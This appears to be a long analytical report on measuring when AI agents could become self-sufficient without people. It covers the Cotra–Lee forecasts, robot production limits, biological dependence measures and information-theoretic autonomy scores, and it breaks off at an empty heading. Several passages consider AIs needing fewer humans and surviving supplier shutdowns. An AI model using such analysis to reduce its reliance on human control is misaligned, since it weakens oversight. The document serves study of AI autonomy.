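Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who wrote about METR's difficulties with long tasks, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there's a 10–20% chance that it never happens. (An older estimate of more than a century, from Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, is weak evidence because it relies on difficulty ratings from language models.)

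Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually spreads slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well but still aren't everywhere. He also thinks humanoid robots lack good enough hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and apply just the right force, whereas it is hard for robots to pick things up without crushing them.

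Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger limitation than their bodies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers some support for this, noting that surgical robots under human control can be more precise than human hands, and that one such robot can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. But a surgical robot is a specialised machine in a clean room, so it doesn't show that anyone can make a cheap, sturdy hand for use in a mine.

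AI has also developed faster than the designers of robot factories expected. Metzger and colleagues predicted robots as intelligent as mice by 2030, and thought that would be enough to complete their lunar industry. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, judges that AI has already reached about the level of a monkey and is approaching that of a human. If he is right, intelligence no longer limits that plan, although an AI can be intelligent in a data centre without being able to control a robot's fingers.

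Lee's second objection is that robots break down often. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Robots could repair each other, but that would leave them less time for other work. If a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and each repair takes other robots 20 hours, including the time to make the parts, 80 hours are left for everything else. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots do nothing but repair each other. So unreliable robots could still sustain themselves if repairs took little enough work.

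The number of robots is less of an obstacle than Lee suggests, at least if AIs need only millions. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most of these robots can't do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. But if robots became useful and demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million.

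Their main bottleneck is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, and robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers each. Lee imagines a world with 100 million to a billion robots. Even 100 million would take ten years to build at 10 million a year. Much of the disagreement about production is therefore about how many robots the AIs would need.

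### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough to run the supply chain. Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and much of it isn't in any textbook.

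Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at learning to recover the rest by trial and error. Lee questions how large the profits would be, since chip factories have probably already automated most routine tasks and wouldn't necessarily run much faster without people. Cotra answers that the main profit comes from building more factories, and that there aren't enough experts to staff them.

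Cotra's answer seems stronger for chip factories than for the rest of the supply chain. A chip maker has a good reason to record what its best engineers know, but the owner of a small mine or ceramics workshop may not, and the AIs would need those businesses too. She expects general-purpose robots to cover such jobs. Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than Cotra's scenario, because the AIs would probably have worked alongside the experts for years before the experts disappeared.

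### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it. They disagree about how small the number could get before AIs need no people at all. Cotra suggests a stage at which millions of robots do most of the physical work and only thousands of people do the rest, perhaps wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. Lee agrees that AIs could direct a human workforce a decade or more before robots could replace it, but he thinks they would need far more than thousands of people, probably tens of millions.

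His best argument is about geography. If a mine in Chile has one job that robots can't do, someone has to be there to do it. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week. A thousand such sites would require 5,000 people, and a million would require 5 million, even if robots did 99% of the work at each one. The total depends less on the share of work that robots do than on the number of places where they can't do all of it. Cotra's figure of thousands of people would be plausible only if nearly every site could run unstaffed, or if most of the remaining jobs could wait for someone to travel.

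These totals also leave out the people who feed, house and provide medical care for the workers. If each person in the supply chain needs the labour of another 0.6 people, who need the same support themselves, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as large. Anyone publishing an estimate should state whether it includes these supporting people.

Cotra also mentions that very capable AIs might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, in which case the number of humanoid robots would hardly matter. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such machines could take decades to develop. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this disagreement in advance.

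### What would change their minds

Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years. She wants measurements of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies are making. She would also expect machines of any kind to take over more of the work in chip factories and power plants.

Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoid robots became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair more quickly than he expects. They wouldn't need perfect hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Rapid progress in specialised robots, such as those in factories, without many humanoids would support his view that people remain essential, because he expects specialised robots to automate 95–99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people.

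A rapid spread of specialised robots could therefore seem to support both views. Cotra would see the supply chain becoming more automated, while Lee would see people keeping the jobs that matter. Counting the people the AIs still need would be a better test. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track the number over time. Strikes and evacuations could provide some of the data, since they show how long a plant keeps running with nobody there.

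## How biologists measure an organism's dependence on others

Every living thing needs energy and raw materials, and so would an AI population that no longer needed people. An oak makes its own sugar, but only if it gets light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals. Biologists therefore ask which inputs an organism needs and who or what supplies them, which tells them more than asking whether it is independent.

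At the coarsest level, biologists sort organisms by how they live. A free-living organism has no close partner from another species. A facultative partner lives with another species but can manage without it, while an obligate partner can't. *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* explains that biologists call a partnership obligate if at least one side can't complete its life cycle alone. A parasite and its host can fit that definition even though the host would do better without the parasite, so the label doesn't show which partner depends on the other.

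Dependence can also vary within one pair of species. Minter, Lowe and colleagues combined different strains of the single-celled organism *Paramecium bursaria* with strains of the alga that lives inside it in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (2018). Some pairings were facultative and others were mutually dependent. These categories, like levels of autonomy, are useful names but too coarse to measure how much an organism would lose without its partner.

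### Removing the partner

The most direct biological measure is a withdrawal test. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) collected published experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and larger hosts, such as insects, plants and worms. In each experiment, researchers had removed the bacteria and measured how much the host's fitness fell, using measures such as body size, survival or number of offspring.

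| Bacteria removed | Average loss of host fitness |
|---|---|
| Inherited from a parent | 52% |
| Picked up from the environment | 21% |
| Provide nutrients | 43% |
| Provide defence | 28% |
| Inherited, and provide nutrients | 61% |
| Picked up from the environment, and provide nutrients | 19% |

A 61% loss gives a withdrawal ratio R of 0.39. Fisher and colleagues suggest that hosts come to depend most on bacteria that every generation inherits and uses, but the pattern has exceptions. A giant marine tubeworm picks up its bacteria from the environment each generation and can't live without them. Some aphids inherit a defensive bacterium and show no noticeable loss when researchers remove it.

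The result for defensive bacteria depends heavily on the test conditions. If parasitic wasps kill 40% of unprotected insects and 10% of protected ones, removing the protective bacteria lowers survival from 90% to 60%, so R is 0.67. In a laboratory without wasps, R is 1, and the bacteria seem useless. Fisher and colleagues warn that unnatural numbers of enemies could distort their figures for defence. A company's measurement would be distorted in the same way if it tested its need for a security reviewer during a week when nobody attacked its agents.

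Some partners also can't be removed, because antibiotics don't reach them or would poison the host. Hosts with such partners are probably among the most dependent, so the averages in the table may be too low.

### Leaving out one nutrient at a time

An organism that can't make a compound it needs is an auxotroph for that compound, and one that can make it is a prototroph. People are auxotrophs for vitamin C, while most other mammals make their own. To find a bacterium's auxotrophies, biologists grow it in a defined medium, a liquid whose ingredients are all known, and leave out one ingredient at a time.

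In *An experimentally validated manually curated genome-scale metabolic model of Enterococcus faecium TX0016*, Rasmi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested which amino acids a bacterium that causes hospital infections needs from its surroundings. They grew it overnight with all 20 of the amino acids that make up proteins, washed the cells twice, and moved them to media that each lacked one amino acid. If the cells grew, the researchers washed them and moved them to fresh medium again, because the cells might have been using traces of the missing amino acid carried over from the earlier medium. If each move carried over 1% of the old liquid, three moves would leave a millionth of the original amount.

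A dropout experiment also needs controls. *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species* describes a test with 20 media that each lacked a different amino acid, plus one medium with all 20 amino acids and one with none. If the bacteria don't grow in the medium with all 20 amino acids, they need something else that is missing. If they grow in the medium with none, they can make every amino acid themselves.

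How long researchers wait for growth also affects how many strains they count as dependent. In *Low Levels of Amino Acid Auxotrophy Among Environmental Pseudomonas Isolates*, researchers retested 24 strains of bacteria that had grown poorly or not at all without amino acids in a first screen. In a defined medium, 18 grew consistently, four caught up only after 48 hours, and two still hadn't grown. Someone who stopped after a day could have counted six auxotrophs (strains that can't make an amino acid they need) instead of two.

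Removing ingredients one at a time can miss dependence on a group of them, as with the two people who know the same password. For example, a bacterium may be able to convert either of two amino acids into the other but be unable to make either from scratch. It then grows when one is missing but not when both are. Testing every pair of the 20 amino acids takes 190 experiments, and testing every possible combination takes more than a million, so biologists need some idea of which combinations to test.

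### Predicting needs from genes

Biologists can predict which amino acids a bacterium needs to be given by checking its genome for the enzymes that make each one. This is much quicker than growing the bacterium in 20 media, but it often gives the wrong answer. *Filling gaps in bacterial amino acid biosynthesis pathways with high-throughput genetics* examined 12 bacteria that grow without any added amino acids. A public database had predicted that each of them needed at least two.

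One reason is that bacteria use enzymes nobody has identified. Most bacteria make the amino acid glycine with a single well-known enzyme, but the gut bacterium *Bifidobacterium breve* makes glycine without it. In *Novel enzymes for amino acid biosynthesis in diverse bacteria and archaea* (2026), Price, Trotter and colleagues found two genes that *B. breve* needs when it has no glycine. They put these genes into an *E. coli* strain that couldn't make glycine, and the strain grew. After they added discoveries like this to their prediction software, the average number of unexplained gaps per genome fell from 1.4 to 0.7 across 208 microbes known to make all their own amino acids.

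An organism that lacks every known pathway for making a product may still be able to make it, just as an agent that fails a bank's identity check may still be able to pay for computing power.

Predictions can also look more accurate than they are. Rasmi and colleagues' computer model correctly identified every amino acid that their bacterium needed, but only after they had refined it using the results of the growth experiments. Its 100% score therefore shows that the model fits this bacterium, but not that it would predict the needs of another one.

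### What a metabolic network has to import

Borenstein and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2008. They treated an organism's metabolism as a network of compounds and looked for the ones the organism can't make. *RevEcoR*, which describes software for this method, defines the *seed set* as the smallest set of compounds that the organism can't make from others in the network and from which it can make all the rest.

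Suppose an organism uses six compounds, A to F, in four reactions:

- A → C
- B ⇄ D (each can turn into the other)
- C + D → E
- E → F

To find the seed set, we draw an arrow from each ingredient to each product and group compounds that can turn into each other. B and D form one group, and each of the other four compounds is its own group. We then look for groups that no arrow enters from outside. Nothing produces A, and nothing outside their group produces B or D, so the organism has to import A and either B or D. Because B and D are equally good candidates, the software gives each a confidence score of 1/2, while A gets 1.

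This organism imports two of its six compounds, or a third. Real organisms import a much smaller share. Borenstein and colleagues applied the method to 478 species of microbes and found that seeds made up about 8–11% of the compounds in each network, according to *Cell functional enviromics*.

A count of seeds doesn't measure how hard they are to get. If the organism loses the enzyme that turns A into C, it has to import C instead of A, and the number of imports stays at two. But A might be a common sugar and C a compound that only one other species makes.

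The method can also miss a need. If the organism loses the enzyme that turns E into F, F no longer appears in any reaction and drops out of the network. The seed set doesn't change, even though the organism now has to get F from its environment. To avoid this, the network has to include the reactions that use up each final product.

The arrows are another simplification, because they show each ingredient as enough by itself. Suppose X and Y combine to make Z, and Z then turns back into X. An arrow from Y enters the group formed by X and Z, so the method lists only Y as an import. But the organism also needs some X to start with, because it can't make Z from Y alone.

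Despite these problems, seed sets are useful for organisms that are hard to experiment on. *Graph-Based Analysis of the Metabolic Exchanges between Two Co-Resident Intracellular Symbionts* uses them to work out what two bacteria living inside the same insect take from their surroundings. Ghassemi Nedjad, Bolteau and colleagues (2025) developed a newer tool, *Seed2LP*, to find out what to feed microbes that biologists know only from their DNA.

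### Scoring how much a microbe makes for itself

Bacteria in the human gut feed each other vitamins, amino acids and other compounds. *Metabolic independence drives gut microbial colonization and resilience in health and disease* (Watson, Füssel et al., 2023) studied what happens to these bacteria when they lose their usual neighbours. Two healthy donors gave stool for transplant into ten patients with recurrent gut infections. Illness and antibiotics had disrupted the patients' own gut bacteria. The researchers reconstructed 311 bacterial genomes from the donors' samples and followed the patients for up to 336 days after the transplant.

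They then compared the 20 kinds of bacteria that spread most successfully with 20 that often failed to settle. Of 443 known metabolic pathways and other functions, 33 were more common in the successful bacteria and none were more common in the others. Most of the 33 make compounds rather than break them down. About two thirds of the successful bacteria could make vitamin B12, compared with an eighth of the unsuccessful ones. The successful bacteria also had larger genomes, averaging 2.8 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) compared with 1.6 million.

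Watson and colleagues call this ability to make essential compounds *metabolic independence*. Veseli, Chen and colleagues turned it into a score in *Microbes with higher metabolic independence are enriched in human gut microbiomes* (2025). For each of 33 pathways, they calculated the share of steps that a genome has the genes for, then added up the shares. A genome with the genes for every step scores 33, and genomes that score at least 26.4 (80% of the maximum) count as highly independent. Of 338 common gut microbes, 59 met this threshold, and the average score was 24.

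| People | Highly independent share of the microbes detected (median) |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 18.4% |
| Other gut conditions or routine check-ups | 25.5% |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 37.0% |

Some of this difference follows from how Veseli and colleagues chose the pathways. They picked the 33 most clearly enriched in samples from people with bowel disease, so microbes with those pathways were bound to be more common in the same samples. However, 17 of the 33 had also appeared in the transplant study. The researchers also trained a simple program to recognise bowel disease from the pathways. Each time, they chose the pathways afresh from part of the data and tested the program on the rest. It classified 85.6% of the samples correctly.

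They then applied the program to samples from healthy people who took antibiotics for four days. It classified every sample taken before treatment as healthy. The share it classified as healthy fell to its lowest point eight days after the treatment and was back above 90% after six months. This suggests the score reflects disruption in general, not just one disease.

The score has a serious weakness as a measure of what a single microbe can do, because it gives partial credit for incomplete pathways. A genome with 80% of the steps in each of the 33 pathways scores 26.4 and counts as highly independent, although it may not be able to complete a single pathway. A genome with every step in 26 pathways and none in the other seven scores 26, which is too low to count as highly independent.

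*Metabolic adaptation to vitamin auxotrophy by leaf-associated bacteria* found a real case of this problem when it compared 22 strains that needed an added vitamin with 13 that didn't. The absence of one to three particular genes was enough to explain each need, and the strains that needed vitamins weren't systematically missing more steps in the pathways. Veseli and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoff is arbitrary and that it excludes several species that often dominate the gut during bowel disease.

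Independence isn't always an advantage. In healthy people, the highly independent microbes were no more widespread than the others. *Amino acid auxotrophies in human gut bacteria* found that communities with more auxotrophs, which can't make every amino acid they need, tended to be more diverse and more stable. A microbe uses resources to make every compound itself, and doing so helps mainly when the outside supply fails. Likewise, a company may have no reason to build an agent that can work without people when people are easy to reach, and such an agent would look no better in ordinary use.

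### Small genomes and rich surroundings

Biologists have also tried to find out how few genes a cell can live with. The best-known result is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome. Its designers started with a bacterium that had 901 genes, disabled genes at random to see which ones it could do without, and built a smaller genome from the rest. JCVI-syn3.0 has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*). The functions of about 15% of the protein genes are unknown, although the cell stops growing or grows much more slowly without them.

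Testing whether the minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0 can grow doesn't show how much it has lost. It takes about three hours to double, while its natural relative takes one. In a day with unlimited food, one natural cell could become nearly 17 million, while one minimal cell would become 256.

The minimal cell also depends on the people who prepare its food. It lives in a rich medium that supplies many compounds ready-made, and Mushegian and colleagues point out that a different medium could change which genes it needs. Its gene set is therefore minimal only for that medium, and it would need more genes if the medium had fewer nutrients.

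Bacteria that live inside insects can have very small genomes, because the host's cells carry out many of the functions the bacteria need to survive. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest known bacterial genomes, which belong to *Vidania*, bacteria that live in sap-feeding insects called planthoppers. One of these genomes has just 50,141 base pairs, and the only nutrient its bacterium is known to supply to the insect is the amino acid phenylalanine.

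In 2025, a team led by Takuro Nakayama reported a microbe called *Sukunaarchaeum*. Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) describes how the researchers found its unexpected genome among the DNA associated with a single-celled alga from the Pacific. More than half of the genome consists of genes that the microbe needs to reproduce, but it seems to have no genes for processing nutrients or making its own building blocks. *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives in sap-feeding insects, has kept almost the opposite set of abilities. Its genome is even smaller, and it still makes nutrients for its host but has lost much of its ability to reproduce by itself.

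| Organism | Genome size (base pairs) | What it still does | What others supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3.0 | 531,000 | Grows and divides outside other cells | A rich medium, prepared by people |
| *Sukunaarchaeum* | 238,000 | Copies its DNA and makes proteins | Apparently almost all its nutrients and building blocks |
| *Carsonella* | 159,000 | Makes nutrients for its host | Much of what it needs to reproduce |
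| *Vidania*, smallest strain | 50,141 | Makes one amino acid for its host | Almost everything else |

Genome size therefore doesn't rank these organisms by independence. *Sukunaarchaeum* has a larger genome than *Carsonella*, but it would be worse at feeding itself and better at copying itself. This comparison is tentative, because nobody has seen *Sukunaarchaeum* and its host is unknown. Many of its genes don't match any known gene, and the microbial ecologist Puri López-García told Quanta Magazine that there is a slim chance some are metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition.

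The length of an agent's software can be misleading in the same way. A scaffold of 100 lines may be that short only because other companies run the model and the servers.

### When young animals can feed themselves

Young birds and mammals usually depend on their parents at first and become independent gradually. Biologists measure independence by the age at which an animal finds all its own food. This age varies widely across species. Australian brush-turkey chicks dig themselves out of the nest mound and get no care from their parents. A hooded seal pup nurses for about four days, while an orangutan may nurse for eight years.

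Between total dependence and independence, observers can record how much of its food a young animal finds for itself. Suppose a young bird eats 100 caterpillars a day:

| Days since leaving the nest | From its parents | Found by itself | Share found by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 25 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The 40% on day 10 is not a withdrawal ratio, because the parents were still feeding the chick. If they disappeared that day, the hungry chick might search harder and find 80 caterpillars, or it might weaken and find fewer each day until it starved. Only observing an orphaned chick could show which would happen. Similarly, records of how often people help an agent don't show how it would perform without that help.

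Stored food can also make an animal look independent before it is. After a hooded seal pup stops nursing, it lives for weeks on blubber built from its mother's milk before it starts to feed itself. An agent that keeps running for six weeks after somebody stops paying its cloud bill is in much the same position.

### Domestic animals without people

Feral animals, meaning domestic animals and their descendants that live wild, are the closest natural case of becoming independent from people. Pigs, goats, cats, horses and pigeons have all gone feral. The domestic silk moth can't, because its adults can't fly and its caterpillars rely on people to bring them mulberry leaves.

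Dependence on people can differ within a species, as it does in sheep. Soay sheep shed their wool each year and have lived wild on the Scottish islands of St Kilda for centuries. A Merino sheep might do well for its first few months alone, but its wool keeps growing, and without shearing it eventually struggles to move and keep cool.

The better test for a population is whether it would last without new arrivals. Suppose a town has 200 stray cats. Each year 80 die, 50 kittens grow up, and people abandon 30 pets. The population stays at 200, but only because people abandon pets. Without those pets, it would shrink by 15% in the first year and, at that rate, halve in a little over four years. About 0.63 kittens grow up for each cat that dies. The similar ratio for a population of AI agents is the number of copies made per copy lost, and it should leave out copies that people start, just as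 the ratio for cats leaves out abandoned pets.

If people feed the cats, even a ratio above 1 wouldn't show that the cats could live without people. The place also matters, because goats can thrive on an island without predators but die out where there are wolves. Existing feral populations make an average escaped animal's chances of survival look better than they are, since people rarely record the animals that die in their first winter.

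### Applying these measures to AI agents

Some work on machines has already borrowed from biology. Engineers called the parts that a lunar factory couldn't make "vitamin parts", and Lo and Zhao's model applies natural selection to AIs that people repair. But biologists developed dropout experiments and independence scores to study living things, so applying these methods to AI agents is an extrapolation.

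Dropout experiments seem the easiest to adapt. A tester would first list everything the agent gets, as in a defined medium: its instructions, answers to its questions, passwords, money, computing power and the services it uses. The tester would then remove one item at a time, as well as pairs of items that might substitute for each other. The tester would also run one control with everything and another with as little as possible.

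Clearing an agent's notes before a test is like washing bacteria. Suppose an agent saved an engineer's answers in its notes last week. If a tester removes the engineer but leaves the notes, the agent may still do well, just as bacteria can grow on leftover amino acids. Testing with the notes measures how the agent would cope if the engineer left today, while testing without them measures whether it ever needed the engineer.

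Choosing what to measure is harder for agents than for organisms. A biologist can nearly always use growth, survival or the number of offspring, because natural selection acts on all of them. Agents have no equivalent measure, so an agent's score depends on which task the tester picks. For example, an agent might fix software without help but fail to earn money.

Agents can also lose abilities faster than symbionts do, and can regain them. The ancestors of *Vidania* lost genes over about 263 million years, and Michalik and colleagues found no sign that any lineage gained one. A developer can remove an agent's ability to search the web in a minute and restore it in another. Low independence in a symbiont is usually the result of a long history that it can't reverse, but in an agent it may result from a developer's recent choice. Biologists can also infer something about an organism's past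 surroundings from what it needs, while an agent's needs may reflect only what was convenient for its developer.

The biggest difference between organisms and AI agents may be how their supplies end. A gut microbe that needs vitamin B12 can often get it from several other species, which don't coordinate to stop supplying it. Thousands of agents may run on one company's model, and the company can deliberately stop them all at once. If an agent could use any of five suppliers, and each had an independent 10% chance of stopping within a year, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000, compared with one in ten for a single supplier. A list of an agent's needs should therefore state how many separate suppliers can meet each one and whether the agent can switch between them without help, since a spare supplier is of little use to an agent that needs a person to open the account.

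## Measuring self-determination with information theory

A list of an agent's suppliers doesn't show who decides what the agent does next. Two agents can run on the same model and servers while one waits for instructions every few minutes and the other follows its own plan. Researchers in artificial life and theoretical biology have tried to measure this difference by calculating how well a system's own past predicts its next state, and how much knowing its surroundings improves the prediction. Both quantities are in bits, the unit of information theory.

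### Bits and coins

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. If the possible results have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

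I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight, and a friend who tells the truth 90% of the time reports the result. The listener's uncertainty about the coin falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the report provides 0.53 bits of information. A friend who tells the truth half the time would provide no information, while one who always lies would provide the full bit, because the listener can reverse every report.

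### Two ways to split the total

Let S be a system's current state, E the current state of its surroundings, and S′ the system's next state. Together, S and E provide this much information about S′:

I(S′; S, E) = H(S′) − H(S′ given S and E)

Subtracting H(S′ given S) and adding it back splits the total into two parts:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E given S)

This is the chain rule. Starting with the surroundings instead gives a second split:

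I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S given E)

The first split credits the system with everything that can be predicted from its own state, and the surroundings only with what they add to that prediction. The second does the reverse.

In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy based on the second split: I(S′; S given E), with E replaced by the whole history of the surroundings. This works when the system can't influence its surroundings. When the system fully controls its surroundings, the paper recommends I(S′; S) instead, because the second split would attribute the system's own effects to the surroundings.

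In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) use three of the four terms to look for individuals, which they define as things that carry information from their past into their future. They treat individuality as a matter of degree, so an ant colony or a virus can have some of it.

| Term | Krakauer and colleagues' name for it |
|---|---|
| I(S′; S) | Organismal individuality |
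| I(S′; S given E) | Colonial individuality |
| I(S′; E given S) | Environmental determination |

The formulas matter more than the names. In a 2014 preprint, the same researchers expected single organisms, not colonies, to score highly on I(S′; S given E).

### Three toy systems

Suppose a system's state is always 0 or 1, and its surroundings are a fair coin with sides marked 0 and 1, flipped at every step. A copier takes the coin's current value as its next state. A clock alternates between 0 and 1 regardless of the coin. A combiner changes its state if the coin shows 1 and keeps it if the coin shows 0.

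| System | I(S′; S) | I(S′; E given S) | I(S′; E) | I(S′; S given E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combiner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both splits attribute the copier's next state to the coin and the clock's next state to the clock itself. They give different results for the combiner. Neither the combiner's current state nor the coin alone gives any information about the combiner's next state, but together they determine it completely. The first split therefore attributes the whole bit to the surroundings, while the second attributes it to the system.

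Regular surroundings cause a different problem. If the coin's values alternate instead of being random, the copier alternates too, one step behind. Its current state now predicts its next state perfectly, so I(S′; S) rises from 0 to 1 and I(S′; E given S) falls to 0, as for the clock, even though the copier still only copies. An experimenter could tell the two apart by making the surroundings random again, which would disrupt the copier but not the clock. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for systems whose interactions with their surroundings are known.

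A more detailed method, partial information decomposition, divides the total into four parts, and each earlier example is a pure case of one part. The first part is information found only in the system, as with the clock. The second is information found only in the surroundings, as with the copier with a random coin. The third is information found in both, as with the copier with an alternating coin. The fourth is information found only by combining the two, as with the combiner. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the parts for systems that are not pure cases.

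### Seth's regression method

Calculating these terms requires a probability for every combination of states. *Measuring Autonomy by Multivariate Autoregressive Modelling* (Seth, 2007) proposed a simpler method based on Granger causality, a test of whether one series of numbers helps predict another. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, is how much a system's own past improves a prediction based on the past of its surroundings.

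To calculate G-autonomy, we fit one regression that predicts the system from the surroundings' past and another that also includes the system's own past. If the variance of the errors is 4 in the first and 1 in the second, G-autonomy is ln(4/1), or 1.39. If the system's past doesn't help, the variances are equal and the score is 0. When all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, G-autonomy measures the same thing as I(S′; S given E) with longer histories. In this example, that information would be ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

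*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) tried the measure on a simulation of predators and prey, in which evolution increased G-autonomy. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) motivated a new version for groups of variables. An ordinary linear regression adds up the separate effects of variables, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of them. It would give the combiner a G-autonomy of 0, although I(S′; S given E) is 1 bit.

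### Scrambling what a system knows

A system can contain a lot of information about its surroundings that makes no difference to its survival. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) therefore measure how much worse a system survives when its information no longer matches its surroundings.

One of their examples is a bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where. Moving such birds to random places makes their memories useless, and more of them die over the next year. Swapping rocks between fields has almost no effect on how many crumble. Moving a hurricane to a different patch of warm ocean also makes little difference over the next hour.

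In another simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food. The five locations are equally likely, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But it can eat food from one location away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end (probability 1/5), at the right end (1/5) or in the middle three locations (3/5). That takes 1.37 bits, so about 59% of its information is useful for survival.

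Scrambling all 2.32 bits reduced the agent's *viability* by 22.1 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative entropy of the system's state, because a dead system can be in far more states than a living one. They also discuss measuring viability as the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself. For an AI agent, the chance that it is still running after a month would be easier to measure than its entropy.

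Scrambling a system's information can also improve its survival. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if that information were scrambled. And if a system knows about two equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one, scrambling what it knows about just one of them does no harm.

Scrambling measures a system's need for information, while a withdrawal test also detects its need for supplies. A hurricane, for example, can't survive without warm water, but it doesn't need information about *which* warm water it is over.

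### Human messages as the surroundings

We can apply these measures to an AI agent by treating its activity as S and a person's messages as E. Suppose an agent spends each hour writing either code or tests, and a person sends it an instruction every hour. The agent is a copier if the person picks at random between "write code" and "write tests", and a combiner if the person picks at random between "carry on" and "switch". The person has just as much control in both cases, but I(S′; S given E) is 0 bits for the copier and 1 bit for the combiner because the instructions are worded differently.

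Environmental determination, I(S′; E given S), is 1 bit either way, so it seems the best of the three for measuring dependence on people's instructions. It still understates control that people have but rarely use. If the person says "switch" in only one hour out of ten, the measure falls to 0.47 bits, even though the person could redirect the agent at any time.

One short instruction can also determine a week of work. Suppose a manager assigns an agent one of eight equally likely projects on Monday, and the agent then takes 1,000 steps without another message. The choice carries 3 bits of information. Environmental determination therefore averages 0.003 bits per step, so the agent looks almost completely self-determined.

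Including the message history would fix this, since Monday's instruction would count at every step. But Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, warns that with a long history, the 2008 measure may capture only random noise. If an agent always responds in the same way to the same inputs, and the history includes every input since it started, its score is zero, however well it works alone. An agent that picks one of two designs at random on Monday and sticks with it would score 1 bit. Albantakis argues that memory should count towards autonomy in some way, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

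Clocks are a bigger problem for the measure because they can score higher than AI agents. A clock with 60 positions has an I(S′; S) of log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, and an environmental determination of 0, while an agent that chooses between ten kinds of action can't score more than 3.3 bits. The clock also depends completely on its battery, but the measure doesn't capture this, because a battery that supplies constant power has no entropy and so carries no information. For the same reason, it doesn't capture an agent's dependence on electricity and paid bills until the power fails or the bills go unpaid.

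The scores also depend on what counts as the agent. Krakauer and colleagues show that organismal and colonial individuality never fall when the system includes more of its surroundings. Counting an engineer as part of the agent could therefore raise its scores but never lower them. Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for size to find a definite boundary. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule, under which a group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and adding another species makes the prediction worse.

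Another problem is that no information measure can tell two exact copies of an agent apart by their contents, as *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out. If two copies work in step, each one's state predicts the other's next state just as well as it predicts its own. Counting the second copy as part of the first one's surroundings then makes I(S′; S given E) equal 0, even if nobody is directing the agent. The paper proposes separating individuals by intervening on them. For instance, a tester could change one agent and check whether the other changes too.

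### Trials on small artificial agents

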